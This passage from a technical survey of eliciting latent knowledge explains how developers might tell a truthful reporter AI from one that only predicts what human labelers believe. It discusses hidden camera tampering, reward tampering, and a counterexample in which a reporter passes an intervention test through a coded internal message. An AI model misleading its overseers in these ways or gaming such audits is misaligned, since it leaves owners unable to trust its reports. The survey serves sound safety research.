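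*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* addresses a different problem, in which agents could benefit from manipulating a delicate part of their environment. The agent trains on the effect of its action on its objective along permitted paths, while the other variables take their natural distributions. This removes the gain from manipulation even if the real environment would reward it.

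If the labeler reads a question answerer's answer and supporting explanation before deciding what to believe, the answerer could gain by persuading the labeler of a falsehood. A path-specific objective would remove this incentive by comparing the answer with the belief the labeler would have held without seeing it. But it would also remove the reward for honest persuasion. In a hidden theft, the labeler's unprompted belief is "present", so the simulator is still rewarded. A translator that says "gone" and points out a missing reflection in the glass is not, even if its explanation would have convinced the labeler.

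### Mediation analysis

Social scientists use mediation analysis to divide an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Here the developers want to know how much of the diamond's effect on the answers runs through the labeler's belief. To measure this, they need cases in which W and B differ, but an error-free training set has none.

A simple linear fit shows how complete the failure is. Code "present" as 1 and "gone" as 0, and suppose that

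A = aW + bB.

Because W equals B in every training case, the data determine only that a + b = 1. The translator corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, the simulator corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1, and a = b = 0.5 fits the data just as well. Adding another 10,000 cases where W equals B would leave the coefficients as uncertain as before.

Now suppose that 20 of the cases were hidden thefts and someone later worked out the truth about them. The simulator's answers follow B in all 20, so the fit gives b = 1. This correctly identifies the simulator, but the causal reading is false because B has no effect on A. Mediation analysis ordinarily assumes that the intermediate variable and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause, but in the vault the image causes both. Measuring the image and holding it constant brings back the original difficulty, because the labeler believes whatever the image shows and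 so B no longer varies.

### Incentive criteria

The definitions so far apply to a particular reporter. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, instead defines the incentives that a training objective creates for any optimal system. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent can influence its utility through that variable.

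Both concepts have tests that require a causal influence diagram but no probabilities. The tests are *sound*, meaning that if a diagram fails one, no environment with that diagram contains the incentive. They are also *complete*, meaning that if a diagram passes, at least one such environment contains it.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a three-part test for response incentives. First, there must be a directed path from the decision to the utility. Second, the variable must be something the agent observes or have a directed path to such an observation. Third, that observation must still carry information about the utility given the decision and all the other observations.

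In the vault, the decision is A, the utility is 1 if A matches L, and the agent observes W, T and C through the predictor's state. The test gives these results:

- **B** leads only to the label and the score. The agent never observes it or anything it affects, so there can be no response incentive on it.
- **C** can have a response incentive, since the agent observes the image and the image determines the label.
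- **W** can have one too, but only by way of the image. Once the agent knows the image, W adds nothing about what the labeler will write.

The last result gives a graphical reason why the score does not favour the translator: reading the entry for W cannot improve a prediction of the label.

*Agent Incentives* also connects response incentives with *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if a protected characteristic, such as race, had been different. All optimal policies violate this requirement if and only if the characteristic has a response incentive. The proposed honesty condition has the same form, with the labeler's belief in place of the protected characteristic.

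A lender that uses postcodes instead of race can still fail the fairness test, because race may affect where people live, so changing it would change the postcode. The simulator passes the corresponding test because its proxy for belief is the image, which is a cause of the belief and not an effect of it. Changing the belief therefore changes neither the image nor the simulator's answer.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes the incentive intuitively: if the agent could choose how its decision influences the variable, independently of its influence on everything else, would the choice matter? In the vault, the labeler writes the label without hearing the answer, so no directed path runs from A through B to the score, and the simulator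 has no incentive to change anyone's mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* also proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a path. On that account, a simulator trained this way does not intend to deceive, even when it tells the owner that a stolen diamond is safe.

If the labeler does hear the answer first, the diagram gains an arrow from A to B, which makes the incentive possible but doesn't show that it exists. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present, because a variable need not depend on every variable with an arrow into it.

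The criteria are more informative about the part of the vault system that chooses actions, because its actions affect the footage that people rate. Everitt and colleagues study this kind of incentive as *RF-input tampering*, or inappropriately influencing the information that a reward function receives about the world. The diagram therefore helps explain why a plan might fake the footage. It cannot show whether the reporter would mention the fake, because the criteria describe the decision problem, and the translator and the simulator are both solutions to it.

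### Staged tampering as a causal test

Christiano's shortform note calls for interventions that leave the labeler mistaken, some of which people can carry out. For example, an operator plays a recording of the diamond into the camera line in two trials and removes the diamond in only one of them. Only the translator's answer changes between the trials.

If a reporter gets such pairs right, the diamond affects its answer through a path that does not include the image. This path-specific effect could not be detected from the training data. The test does not require access to the network's internals, and it can be run on the reporter the owner plans to use.

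The test's coverage depends on which tricks the operator can stage. If the developers draw 50 staged thefts at random from a list of tricks and the reporter makes no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on that list is below about 6 percent. With 300 thefts, the figure falls to about 1 percent. The test gives no bound for tricks that are not on the list. The stronger simulator, which reasons carefully with human concepts, would also make no mistakes on the staged thefts.

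Christiano's note suggests adding such cases to the training set. This penalizes the plain simulator, but it also makes the operator the labeler for the staged cases, and the operator's belief equals W in all of them. The coefficients in the mediation formula again cannot be separated, with the operator's beliefs in place of the original labeler's. Developers who want a test therefore have to keep some kinds of trick out of training, and the test loses value if they keep adjusting the training until the reporter passes.

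Friedl and colleagues draw two situations, one where the evaluator observes the truth and one where it does not. Staging creates the first situation, but the owner needs answers in the second.

Something that can only be inferred now may be directly observable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its predicted position by one degree. The vault's owner could similarly record the reporter's answers and grade them years later, when someone opens the vault and examines the stone. This is a more demanding test than staging thefts, because it can include thefts whose method nobody understood. The translator would have reported such a theft at the time, whereas the stronger simulator would have missed it. But the owner has to wait for such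 a theft to happen and be discovered, and the thefts that are eventually discovered may differ from those that never are.

Christiano's note also mentions definitions based on the closest possible world. Developers might ask what the right answer would be in a world much like this one, except that the camera shows something false. Someone in the actual world must label that imagined case, so a reporter could learn to predict what people here would say about it. Reinforcement-learning researchers already use feedback on hypothetical situations, sometimes called *decoupled feedback*, and Everitt and colleagues note that many methods against reward tampering rely on it or a related technique. Decoupled feedback can keep an agent from influencing its own feedback, but it doesn't give the labeler any new information.

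### Retraining with different labelers

Another intervention changes the labelers instead of the vault. The developers keep the predictor, training cases and reporter's starting weights the same, but train a second reporter on labels from people with different beliefs. If the two reporters later give different answers, the labelers' beliefs have affected the answers.

Beliefs that don't change the labels cannot have this effect. On the 1,000 faultless cases, people who know about looped recordings write the same labels as people who have never heard of them. If the random choices during training are also the same, training on either group's labels produces the same reporter, even if that reporter is a simulator.

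So the developers need some cases where the groups disagree. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases are hidden thefts, which an informed group marks "gone" and a trusting group marks "present". The 980 labels the groups share fix the meaning of the words, which removes the problem with reversing every belief at once. The developers then ask both reporters about new hidden thefts.

If the trusting group's reporter answers "present" and the informed group's answers "gone", the trusting group's reporter has learned the mistake from its training labels. If both answer "gone", the trusting group's reporter has given the true answer despite 20 training labels to the contrary. That would be evidence that training favours true answers over a perfect fit to the labels, or at least that it treats 2 percent of the labels as noise. Repeating the experiment with 50, 100 or 200 hidden thefts would show how well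 that tendency holds up as the number of wrong labels grows. However, the stronger simulator could also answer "gone" in both cases, because a careful person who knew about looped recordings would reach that conclusion.

One advantage of this experiment over staging is that nobody needs to know W for the later comparison, so the developers can use it even in cases that nobody can check. If two reporters read the same predictor and give opposite answers about the same diamond, at least one of them is not a translator. But the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which reporter is wrong, and agreement is weak evidence that both are translators, because the two groups may share a false belief.

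Changing labelers cannot vary knowledge that no available labeler has, which is the central difficulty with an attack outside all human concepts, such as the imagined flaw in the camera's transistors. A comment on the post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* describes a related obstacle, which is that developers cannot run the entire training process many times in different worlds where humans are different. Changing the reporter's labelers also leaves the predictor's training data unchanged, and those data may contain plenty of evidence about how people in general think. According to the post, some of this evidence is likely to leak in almost any environment, for instance through objects that people have made. A reporter that relied on a general model of people, rather than a model of its particular labelers, might give the same answers after the change.

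### Cases that nobody can check

A case is *checkable* if someone can find out where the diamond is, by staging the theft or by discovering it later. A reporter could give the translator's answer in every checkable case and, in all others, the answer any available labeler would believe. Neither staged tampering nor later discoveries would distinguish this reporter from the translator. If the labelers all agree about the uncheckable cases, retraining with different labelers would not expose it either. Yet it would be wrong about every uncheckable theft in which the film looks normal. The argument resembles the one behind Theorem 5.2, except that here the developers' tests, as well as their training, fail to rule out the reporter.

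Such a reporter is less contrived than it may seem. It would have to know which cases people can check, but the stronger simulator comes close to it without that knowledge, because it tends to be right where people could work out the truth and wrong where they could not. The exceptions are thefts that no one could have understood but that someone later discovers by opening the vault. Those would expose the stronger simulator, but only after the owner had relied on its answers.

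## What counts as the intended answer

In the running example, the intended answer is easy to state because the predictor's state has an entry for the diamond and uses the owner's categories, "present" and "gone". A trained network may represent the vault in categories that no person uses. Developers then need to explain what it means for the network to know that the diamond is gone, and which human sentence expresses what it knows.

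### Tracking the truth

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, borrows an account of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Someone knows a claim p if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. They believe p.
3. If p were false, they would not believe it.
4. If p were true, they would believe it.

The third condition excludes beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose a prankster plays a recording of the diamond into the camera line but leaves the diamond alone. The labeler believes the diamond is present, has good reason to, and is right. But the labeler would have believed the same if the diamond had been stolen, so this is not knowledge. Accounts with this condition date from the early 1970s. According to *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, philosophers widely credited them with solving many puzzles of this kind, though the accounts also ran into difficulties.

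In ELK, whether a predictor meets the third condition can depend on how one reads "would". Demski imagines a predictor that has seen someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere with the rest, so it knows that the last domino will fall. If an outsider held the last domino upright, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so it fails the third condition when "would" refers to an intervention. Demski prefers to read "would" as a conditional probability. On that reading, when the last domino stays up, usually nobody has pushed the first one, and the predictor doesn't expect the last one to fall.

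On this reading, the third and fourth conditions together require a strong correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. Demski drops the first condition because developers cannot check it and calls the second the main challenge of ELK.

By this standard, the simulator does worse than the translator only on hidden thefts, where the developers don't know the truth. Demski himself warns against assuming that a high correlation in training will stay high once the system is in use.

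### Translating between points of view

Truth-tracking concerns how reliable the reporter is, but not how it should turn the predictor's state into words. Demski compares the predictor's view to first-person language such as "left" and "right", whose meaning depends on which way the speaker is facing. Words such as "west" mean the same to everyone, and he calls a shared language of this kind a *third-person perspective*. To judge someone else's beliefs, a person translates those beliefs and their own into this language and checks whether they match. A judge who is wrong about the world will therefore also misjudge other people's answers.

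A small example shows what such a translation keeps and loses. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, numbered 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. Event A happens if the rightmost digit is 1, B if the middle digit is 1, and C if the leftmost digit is 1. The actual world is 5, or 101, so A and C happen and B does not.

One agent can observe A and B, and another can observe B and C. If the first agent sees that A is true and B is false, it gives worlds 1 and 5 a probability of 50 percent each. In the second agent's terms, this is a probability of 0 for B and 50 percent for C. From the second agent's perspective, the first agent knows about B, because it is right about B in every world, but not about C, because it always gives C 50 percent.

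The translation does not work in reverse. Someone who receives only "no B, and C at 50 percent" must spread their belief over worlds 0, 1, 4 and 5, which puts A back at 50 percent. The first agent's knowledge of A is lost because the second agent's view does not include A. The intended answer about the diamond must therefore be given in the shared view, which includes events that the labeler cannot observe.

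The shared view also needs the right background probabilities. If world 5 had been three times as likely as world 1, the first agent would have assigned C a probability of 75 percent based on its observations. The second agent could then have learned something about C from an observation of A, just as developers hope to learn something about the diamond from a predictor's unfamiliar internal variables.

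Demski proposes treating the predictor's whole computation as evidence of this kind. The shared view would assign probabilities to everything people might ask about and to every computation the predictor might perform. The right answer to a question would be the probability this view assigns given the computation that actually occurred. But the shared view could be used to interpret an unfamiliar set of concepts only if it already covered worlds built on those concepts and gave sensible probabilities to human questions in them. Demski concedes that this requires solving a translation problem first.

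He also considers using the view people would reach with unlimited time to study the predictor. This is impractical, but he offers it as a benchmark because those people would already have adopted the answers of any better reporter they could rationally come to trust.

### Mirrored changes

Demski long believed that the right test of a translation was *counterfactual correspondence*. A translation passes if a hypothetical change on one side and its consequences have counterparts on the other. In the owner's causal graph, tampering changes the image but does not move the diamond. If altering the part of the network that a reporter reads as "tampering" also alters the part it reads as "the diamond", the reporter has probably misread one of them.

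The owner's causal beliefs may be wrong, so Demski suggests averaging the mismatch over several causal models, weighting each model by how probable people find it. A reporter is probably bad if its answers fit only improbable models.

The test works for a computer model of a hurricane that calculates each moment from the one before. Raising the air pressure at one point in the model has consequences that resemble those in a real storm. It breaks down when a system reasons backwards from effects to causes. If the predictor infers from the image that the diamond is present, then altering the image inside the network changes its estimate of the diamond, even though no photograph ever moved a diamond. The direct translator could fail the test for this reason. What matters is what the predictor believes would follow from a change, rather than what follows inside the machine, and finding that out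 again requires a translation. (Demski's attempt to get around this has the reporter itself make changes to the predictor.)

### Cells and gliders

An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the AI and the human divide the world into different things. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an exact example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to a fixed local rule. The AI models every cell. The human sees only a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, each 10 million cells on a side, that shows the number of live cells in each block and refreshes every 100 million steps.

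The human explains these pictures with three concepts. "Still life" stays as it is, "soup" churns unpredictably, and "gliders" are small patterns that travel diagonally. People label the training questions, such as whether a region will be soup or still life in 100 frames, with hindsight. Their own model is too coarse to predict this, so an AI that answers well has to simulate the cells and then convert the result into soup, still life and gliders.

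It could convert in two ways. Let m be a state of the AI's model, h a state of the human's model, and write O_M(m) and O_H(h) for the observations that each would produce. The intended translation f matches states directly, so f(m) is the human description of m. The indirect translation g passes through the observations:

g(m) = P(h | O_H(h) = O_M(m)).

Under g, the AI works out what the human would see and then makes the inference the human would make about what is there. The translations f and g give different answers when the observations are misleading. For example, if some soup keeps its own cell counts constant, f classifies it as soup and g classifies it as still life. In the vault example, f corresponds to the direct translator and g to the human simulator.

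Training may favor g for much the same reason that it may favor the simulator: g reuses models the AI needs anyway, whereas f requires additional links between cells and concepts.

Requiring the translation to respect the passage of time does not rule out bad translations. Under this requirement, translating a state and then applying the human's rules should give the same result as letting the cells evolve and then translating. A translation that turns every state into an empty grid passes this test perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty. The true translation may do worse. Someone who has never heard of a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders indefinitely, would give almost no chance to a billion gliders emerging from soup, so an accurate report of a gun at work would look nearly impossible by the human's rules. Developers therefore cannot simply choose the reporter whose account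 people find most plausible.

Even f discards information. If the AI models bacteria and the human has only the concept "sick", the intended answer will mention the sickness but not its cause. Similarly, the intended answer might not mention microscopic machines that were about to overpower everyone. One reply is that events outside human concepts matter only if they lead to things humans do have concepts for, such as injury or loss of control, and a good translation would report those consequences. This is reasonable as long as the AI has worked them out, but an answer about the present state of the vault might still omit the fact its owner would most want to know.

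### Cheap interpretations

A logician would object that even a guarantee that the reporter is a translator would ensure very little. A translator maps each human term to some part of the predictor and always reports what that part contains, but training may still produce the wrong mapping.

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns its terms to objects and relations. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. Logicians routinely build such interpretations out of natural numbers. A large network also has plenty of material for building one, but because it is finite, there is no guarantee that one can be built. The labeler's answers are the only feedback, and nothing from the predictor corrects a misinterpretation, so training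 favors whichever interpretation makes the most of those answers true.

In the vault, that dictionary is very simple, linking "the diamond is present" to the entry for the camera image. Under this interpretation, every label is true, including the 20 mistaken labels for hidden thefts in the earlier example. The resulting reporter never misstates what it reads, yet it always gives the same answer as the human simulator. More labels and a preference for simple dictionaries would not eliminate this dictionary, though they would eliminate far-fetched ones, such as one that links "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs.

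Counterfactual correspondence gives some protection. Under the faulty dictionary, tampering changes "the diamond", which contradicts the owner's causal graph. But a more thorough reinterpretation could also change the meaning of "tampering". Each additional word or causal link makes a consistent misreading harder to find, but there is no proof that only the intended reading will remain.

The objection also affects what developers should aim for. A reporter that always gave the true state of the vault would have to correct the predictor's mistakes, which amounts to automating science. A translator only has to report what the predictor believes, right or wrong, under the intended interpretation. That is a smaller task, but it requires a definition of belief.

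### Belief defined by behavior

Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the agent's own probabilities. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, instead defines belief by the agent's behavior, as Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The definition applies to agents in a *structural causal game*, which resembles a causal influence diagram but can have several agents. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false.

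An agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes a false claim, and the first agent does not believe that claim. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its type and either defends or retreats while an opponent watches. The opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

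In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points for defending, against 1 for retreating and being attacked. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and get 3 points if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaller also does not believe that it is strong, so it deceives the opponent.

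The last condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type. Its behavior does not respond to its type, so by this definition it does not believe that it is weak either, although it has observed that it is. Similarly, the human simulator gives the same answer for a given image whether or not the diamond is there, so by this definition it has no belief about the diamond. The definition therefore does not capture the complaint that the system knows about the theft and does not report it. Under the definition, the predictor would have such a belief only if some other output, such as a prediction of later footage, depended on the diamond.

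Sahbane and colleagues also turn the definition into an algorithm that checks a policy for deception in every possible setting of a game. They tested it in the war game and in a second game, where one agent sees a number and gains only by influencing another agent's bet on it. In the second game, the agent learned nothing when trained with a path-specific objective, which removed that influence. When training rejected only deceptive policies, the agent learned to report the number honestly. The definition can thus separate honest influence from deceptive influence, whereas the path-specific objective removes both. But the algorithm has to calculate whether the disputed claim is true, which is easy in a toy game with known rules. The vault's owner can't do this when a theft is hidden.

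### Belief as an internal state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that a language model's behavior is enough to reveal its beliefs. A model produces only text, and nobody can pay it for accurate forecasts. But researchers can read and alter its internal state. They often read it with a *probe*, a small separate model that takes the network's activations and outputs a verdict such as "true" or "false". Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting what a probe finds as a belief, and a representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

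**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs. Such beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that the accuracy of probes fell from over 80 percent on common facts to between 40 and 60 percent once they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly".

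**Coherence** means that the beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer should be confident that it is one or the other. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a representation that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can also pass such tests.

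**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so researchers can apply a probe trained on statements about cities to questions whose answers they don't know. This requirement is more practical than philosophical, since a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody could decode. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

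**Use** means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output, as a person relies on a belief. Suppose researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation.

A representation of what labelers believe could do well on the first three standards, since it is accurate wherever labelers are right, as coherent as their beliefs, and potentially uniform. It may also affect the output, especially in a model trained on human approval. Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to play the role of a belief, which should exclude this one, but they acknowledge that nobody has comprehensive tests for that role because a model's overall algorithm remains opaque.

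The vault example allows a sharper test of use. Suppose the thieves' recording will stop tomorrow. Predicting tomorrow's footage then requires information about whether the diamond is there, and what the labeler believes today can't replace that information. A representation that the predictor uses to make this prediction is a better candidate for its belief about the diamond than one that affects only its answers to the labeler.

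### Natural latents

Finding a belief inside the predictor still leaves the problem of matching it to a human concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a match must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, with a latent variable of their own. The theorem assumes two conditions:

- **Agreement**: both agents assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
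- **Mediation**: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the agent's latent variable is known.

Alice wants a guarantee that whichever latent variable Bob uses will determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies **redundancy**, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. They call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium. Either portion is enough to measure the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no information about the other.

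The proof has two directions. First, anything that can be learned from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. For the converse, we assume that Bob's variable always determines Alice's. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so X₁ must determine Alice's variable. By the same argument, so must X₂.

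If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two latents differ only in what the agents call their values. This partly answers the logician's objection, because a few labels could settle the names. However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents, and that many pairs of observables have no natural latent.

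The guarantee weakens gradually if mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. With two observables, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or tails. The two batches nearly always agree, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

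In the vault example, let X₁ and X₂ be the two cameras' images. If nobody tampers with them, the diamond's presence is a natural latent, because either image reveals it and it explains why they match. Now suppose a later period has 800 days without theft, 150 with open thefts and 50 with hidden thefts, in which the thieves always fake both images. Seeing either image reduces the uncertainty about the diamond from 0.72 bits to 0.27. The theorem then allows up to 0.55 bits of uncertainty to remain in translation, which is most of the original 0.72. Bob could use "what the cameras show" as his latent variable, and Alice could not determine from it whether the diamond was there. The guarantee is therefore weak for the hidden facts that motivate ELK, although it is strong for facts that several observations reveal independently.

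The agreement condition is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes what can go wrong when the agents' predictions only approximately match. Suppose Alice is certain that two random 1,000-bit strings are identical, while Bob gives this a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance and otherwise considers them independent. If Alice is right, seeing the pair gives her 1,000 bits of surprise and Bob about 1,050, a difference of 5 percent. Yet her natural latent is the entire string, while his is approximately nothing, because he sees almost no connection between the strings for a latent to explain.

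In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one reader questions whether realistic agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. For ELK, larger disagreements are likely anyway, since the predictor may forecast the footage much better than its owner can. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement only on the two chosen observables, so it could still apply to parts of the vault that people already predict as well as the predictor does.

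## Interventions on the model's internal state

Even if part of the predictor matches the owner's concept of the diamond, the reporter may not read that part. The direct translator should answer from causes, such as where the diamond is, while the human simulator answers from effects, such as what the camera shows. Both give the same answers on every training case without errors. Developers with access to the predictor's internal state can penalize the reporter for reading effects, or they can change the cause or the effect alone and see whether the answer changes.

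### Charging for late variables

Christiano and colleagues first propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalizing it for all the computation that went into them. The predicted footage is the predictor's final output, so a reporter that needs the footage to locate the diamond looks suspicious. In a neural network, the penalty resembles attaching a question-answering output to every layer and preferring the outputs from earlier layers.

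The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which carry almost no penalty, and redo the rest of the predictor's work itself.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves. Much later the screen rips, and anyone watching can see that the diamond is gone. Say the predictor computes these events in ten stages, with the theft at stage 6 and the rip at stage 9, and the reporter is penalized one point for each stage it reads. The translator can answer "gone" after stage 6. The simulator has to read up to stage 9, because it isn't clear until then that a viewer will notice, so its penalty is three points higher.

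The advantage disappears when the predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Christiano and colleagues imagine a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, but it is still unclear whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. It would then answer "present", and it would be wrong if the robber took the diamond.

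Training favors this early stopper only if stopping early sometimes saves computation on correctly labeled cases. Suppose that in some training cases a technician loops the camera feed at stage 3 as a harmless test, and the predictor computes only at stage 6 that the diamond stays put. Both reporters correctly answer "present", but the penalty is six points for the translator and three for the early stopper. If such cases are common enough, the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

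Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest used related ideas. Some penalized the reporter for the number of activations it read. This fails for a similar reason: on some inputs, what people will believe depends on fewer activations than what is true does. Others tied each question to a small, fixed set of activations. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language and add each one wherever there is room, so no fact has a fixed place.

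### Demski's test

Demski's entry, the only prize-winner in its category, uses the reporter's own answers to decide what to change inside the predictor. It has six steps:

1. Run the predictor on a case and question the reporter about it.
2. Pick a question and a different answer to it, either at random or on a person's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
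4. Recompute everything that the predictor calculates from the changed variables.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state.
6. Have a person judge whether the answers are plausible, and penalize the reporter if they are not.

The developers search for a small change because they want to alter only one fact and its consequences. This works best if the predictor is literally a Bayes net.

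In ordinary training, a simulator can predict the person's verdict because it has the same footage as the person. In Demski's test, the person also knows which change they asked for. The developers reset the reporter after the change, so it receives the altered state as if it had come from an ordinary run. A simulator that predicts what a viewer would conclude from the footage therefore doesn't account for the person's knowledge of the change.

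This disadvantage remains even with a thorough understanding of the predictor. The simulator may accurately represent every variable in the vault, but it still gives the answers that someone who had seen only the video would give.

Unlike staged thefts, the test could cover tricks that no person understands. The person specifies only an outcome, such as "the diamond is gone and the footage looks the same", and the search may find any way of producing it that the predictor represents, including the flaw in the camera's transistors. Even the stronger simulator could therefore fail the test.

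### The test on the vault

On a quiet day in the running example, the predictor's state has W at "present", T at "no" and C at "diamond", and the predictor computes C from W and T. The table gives the results of three possible requests.

| Requested change | Resulting W, T and C | Translator on the diamond | Simulator on the diamond | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is gone | Translator's change: gone, no, empty. Simulator's change: present, no, empty | gone | gone | gone |
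| The camera shows an empty pedestal | present, no, empty | present | gone | present |
| The diamond is gone and the image is unchanged | gone, yes, diamond | gone | present | gone |

The first request does not distinguish the two reporters. The translator answers "gone" when W is "gone", so the search changes W, and recomputing the image empties the pedestal. The simulator answers "gone" when the image shows an empty pedestal, so the search changes only C. Both reporters then describe a missing diamond, an empty pedestal and no tampering, and the person has no reason to object to either description. A longer film might expose the simulator, because the predictor would compute later frames from W, which is still "present". The diamond would then reappear unless the search had altered those frames too, and developers could penalize such larger changes.

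The second request does separate them, without anyone needing to know about a hidden theft. Like feeding a photograph of an empty pedestal into the camera line, it changes only the simulator's answer. This works only if the person treats the request as interference with the camera. Someone who treated the empty pedestal as a discovery would infer a theft and accept the simulator's answer.

The third request is the most direct, but it is unclear how to carry out step 3. The plain simulator never answers "gone" while the image shows a diamond, so a search that relies on its answers will not find a suitable state. Developers could count that failure against the simulator, or they could give the reporter a second output that proposes changes to the predictor. A simulator that accurately modeled the predictor could then propose setting W to "gone" and T to "yes". After the reset, the image would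 show a diamond and the simulator would answer "present", which the person would know was wrong.

### Facts without a fixed place

Step 3 is easier in the vault than in general, because each fact there has its own entry. The Alignment Research Center doubts that reporters can generally be *local*, where "local" means that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables.

Suppose the predictor keeps 41 copies of W and uses all of them to compute the footage, and the translator reports the majority value. The smallest change that makes the translator answer "gone" alters 21 copies and leaves the other 20 at "present". The predictor would then compute the footage from contradictory copies, and the footage might show something that couldn't happen in a vault. The person would penalize the translator for a flaw in the change.

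The Alignment Research Center considered a range of other ways to define the change for reporters that are not local, but did not think any of them worked.

### Changes that carry a coded message

The Alignment Research Center's other counterexample defeats the test even when the search works perfectly. In it, the predictor's state has an extra entry, K, which is 0 in every ordinary run and has no effect on the footage. When K is 0, the reporter behaves like the plain simulator. When K has any other value, the reporter treats that value as a code for a counterfactual and predicts how a person who knew about that counterfactual would answer.

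Let K = 1 mean "the diamond is gone and the image is unchanged". The search only needs to set K to 1, without changing W, T or C. But the reporter's answers are now that the diamond is gone, that there has been tampering, and that the camera shows a diamond. The person finds nothing wrong with these answers.

For the same request, the translator needs changes to two entries and the coded reporter needs only one, so searching for the smallest change favors the coded reporter, even though it is the bad one. In a real hidden theft, K is 0 and the coded reporter wrongly answers "present".

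If training rewards reporters for passing the test, it can favor this code because the code works, even if nobody designed it. However, a code for thousands of different requests would be much harder to learn than a code for a single request.

Developers could reduce the pressure by keeping the test out of training and using it as a final audit. A plain simulator would then have had no training in reading codes, so the audit should catch it. But the audit cannot repair a reporter that fails, so the developers would have to start again. As with staged thefts, the audit loses value if they keep retraining until a reporter passes.

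### Attempts to block the message

Demski noticed that a reporter relying on a coded message always reads the same part of the predictor, whereas a translator reads different parts for different questions. Developers could penalize a reporter for always reading the same part. However, the message could be spread throughout the predictor's state rather than kept in a fixed location.

People who took up the proposal in 2022 considered several other repairs. The simplest is to add random noise after the change to try to wipe out any message. Developers would repeat this many times and penalize a reporter if noise altered its answers more often in changed states than in real ones.

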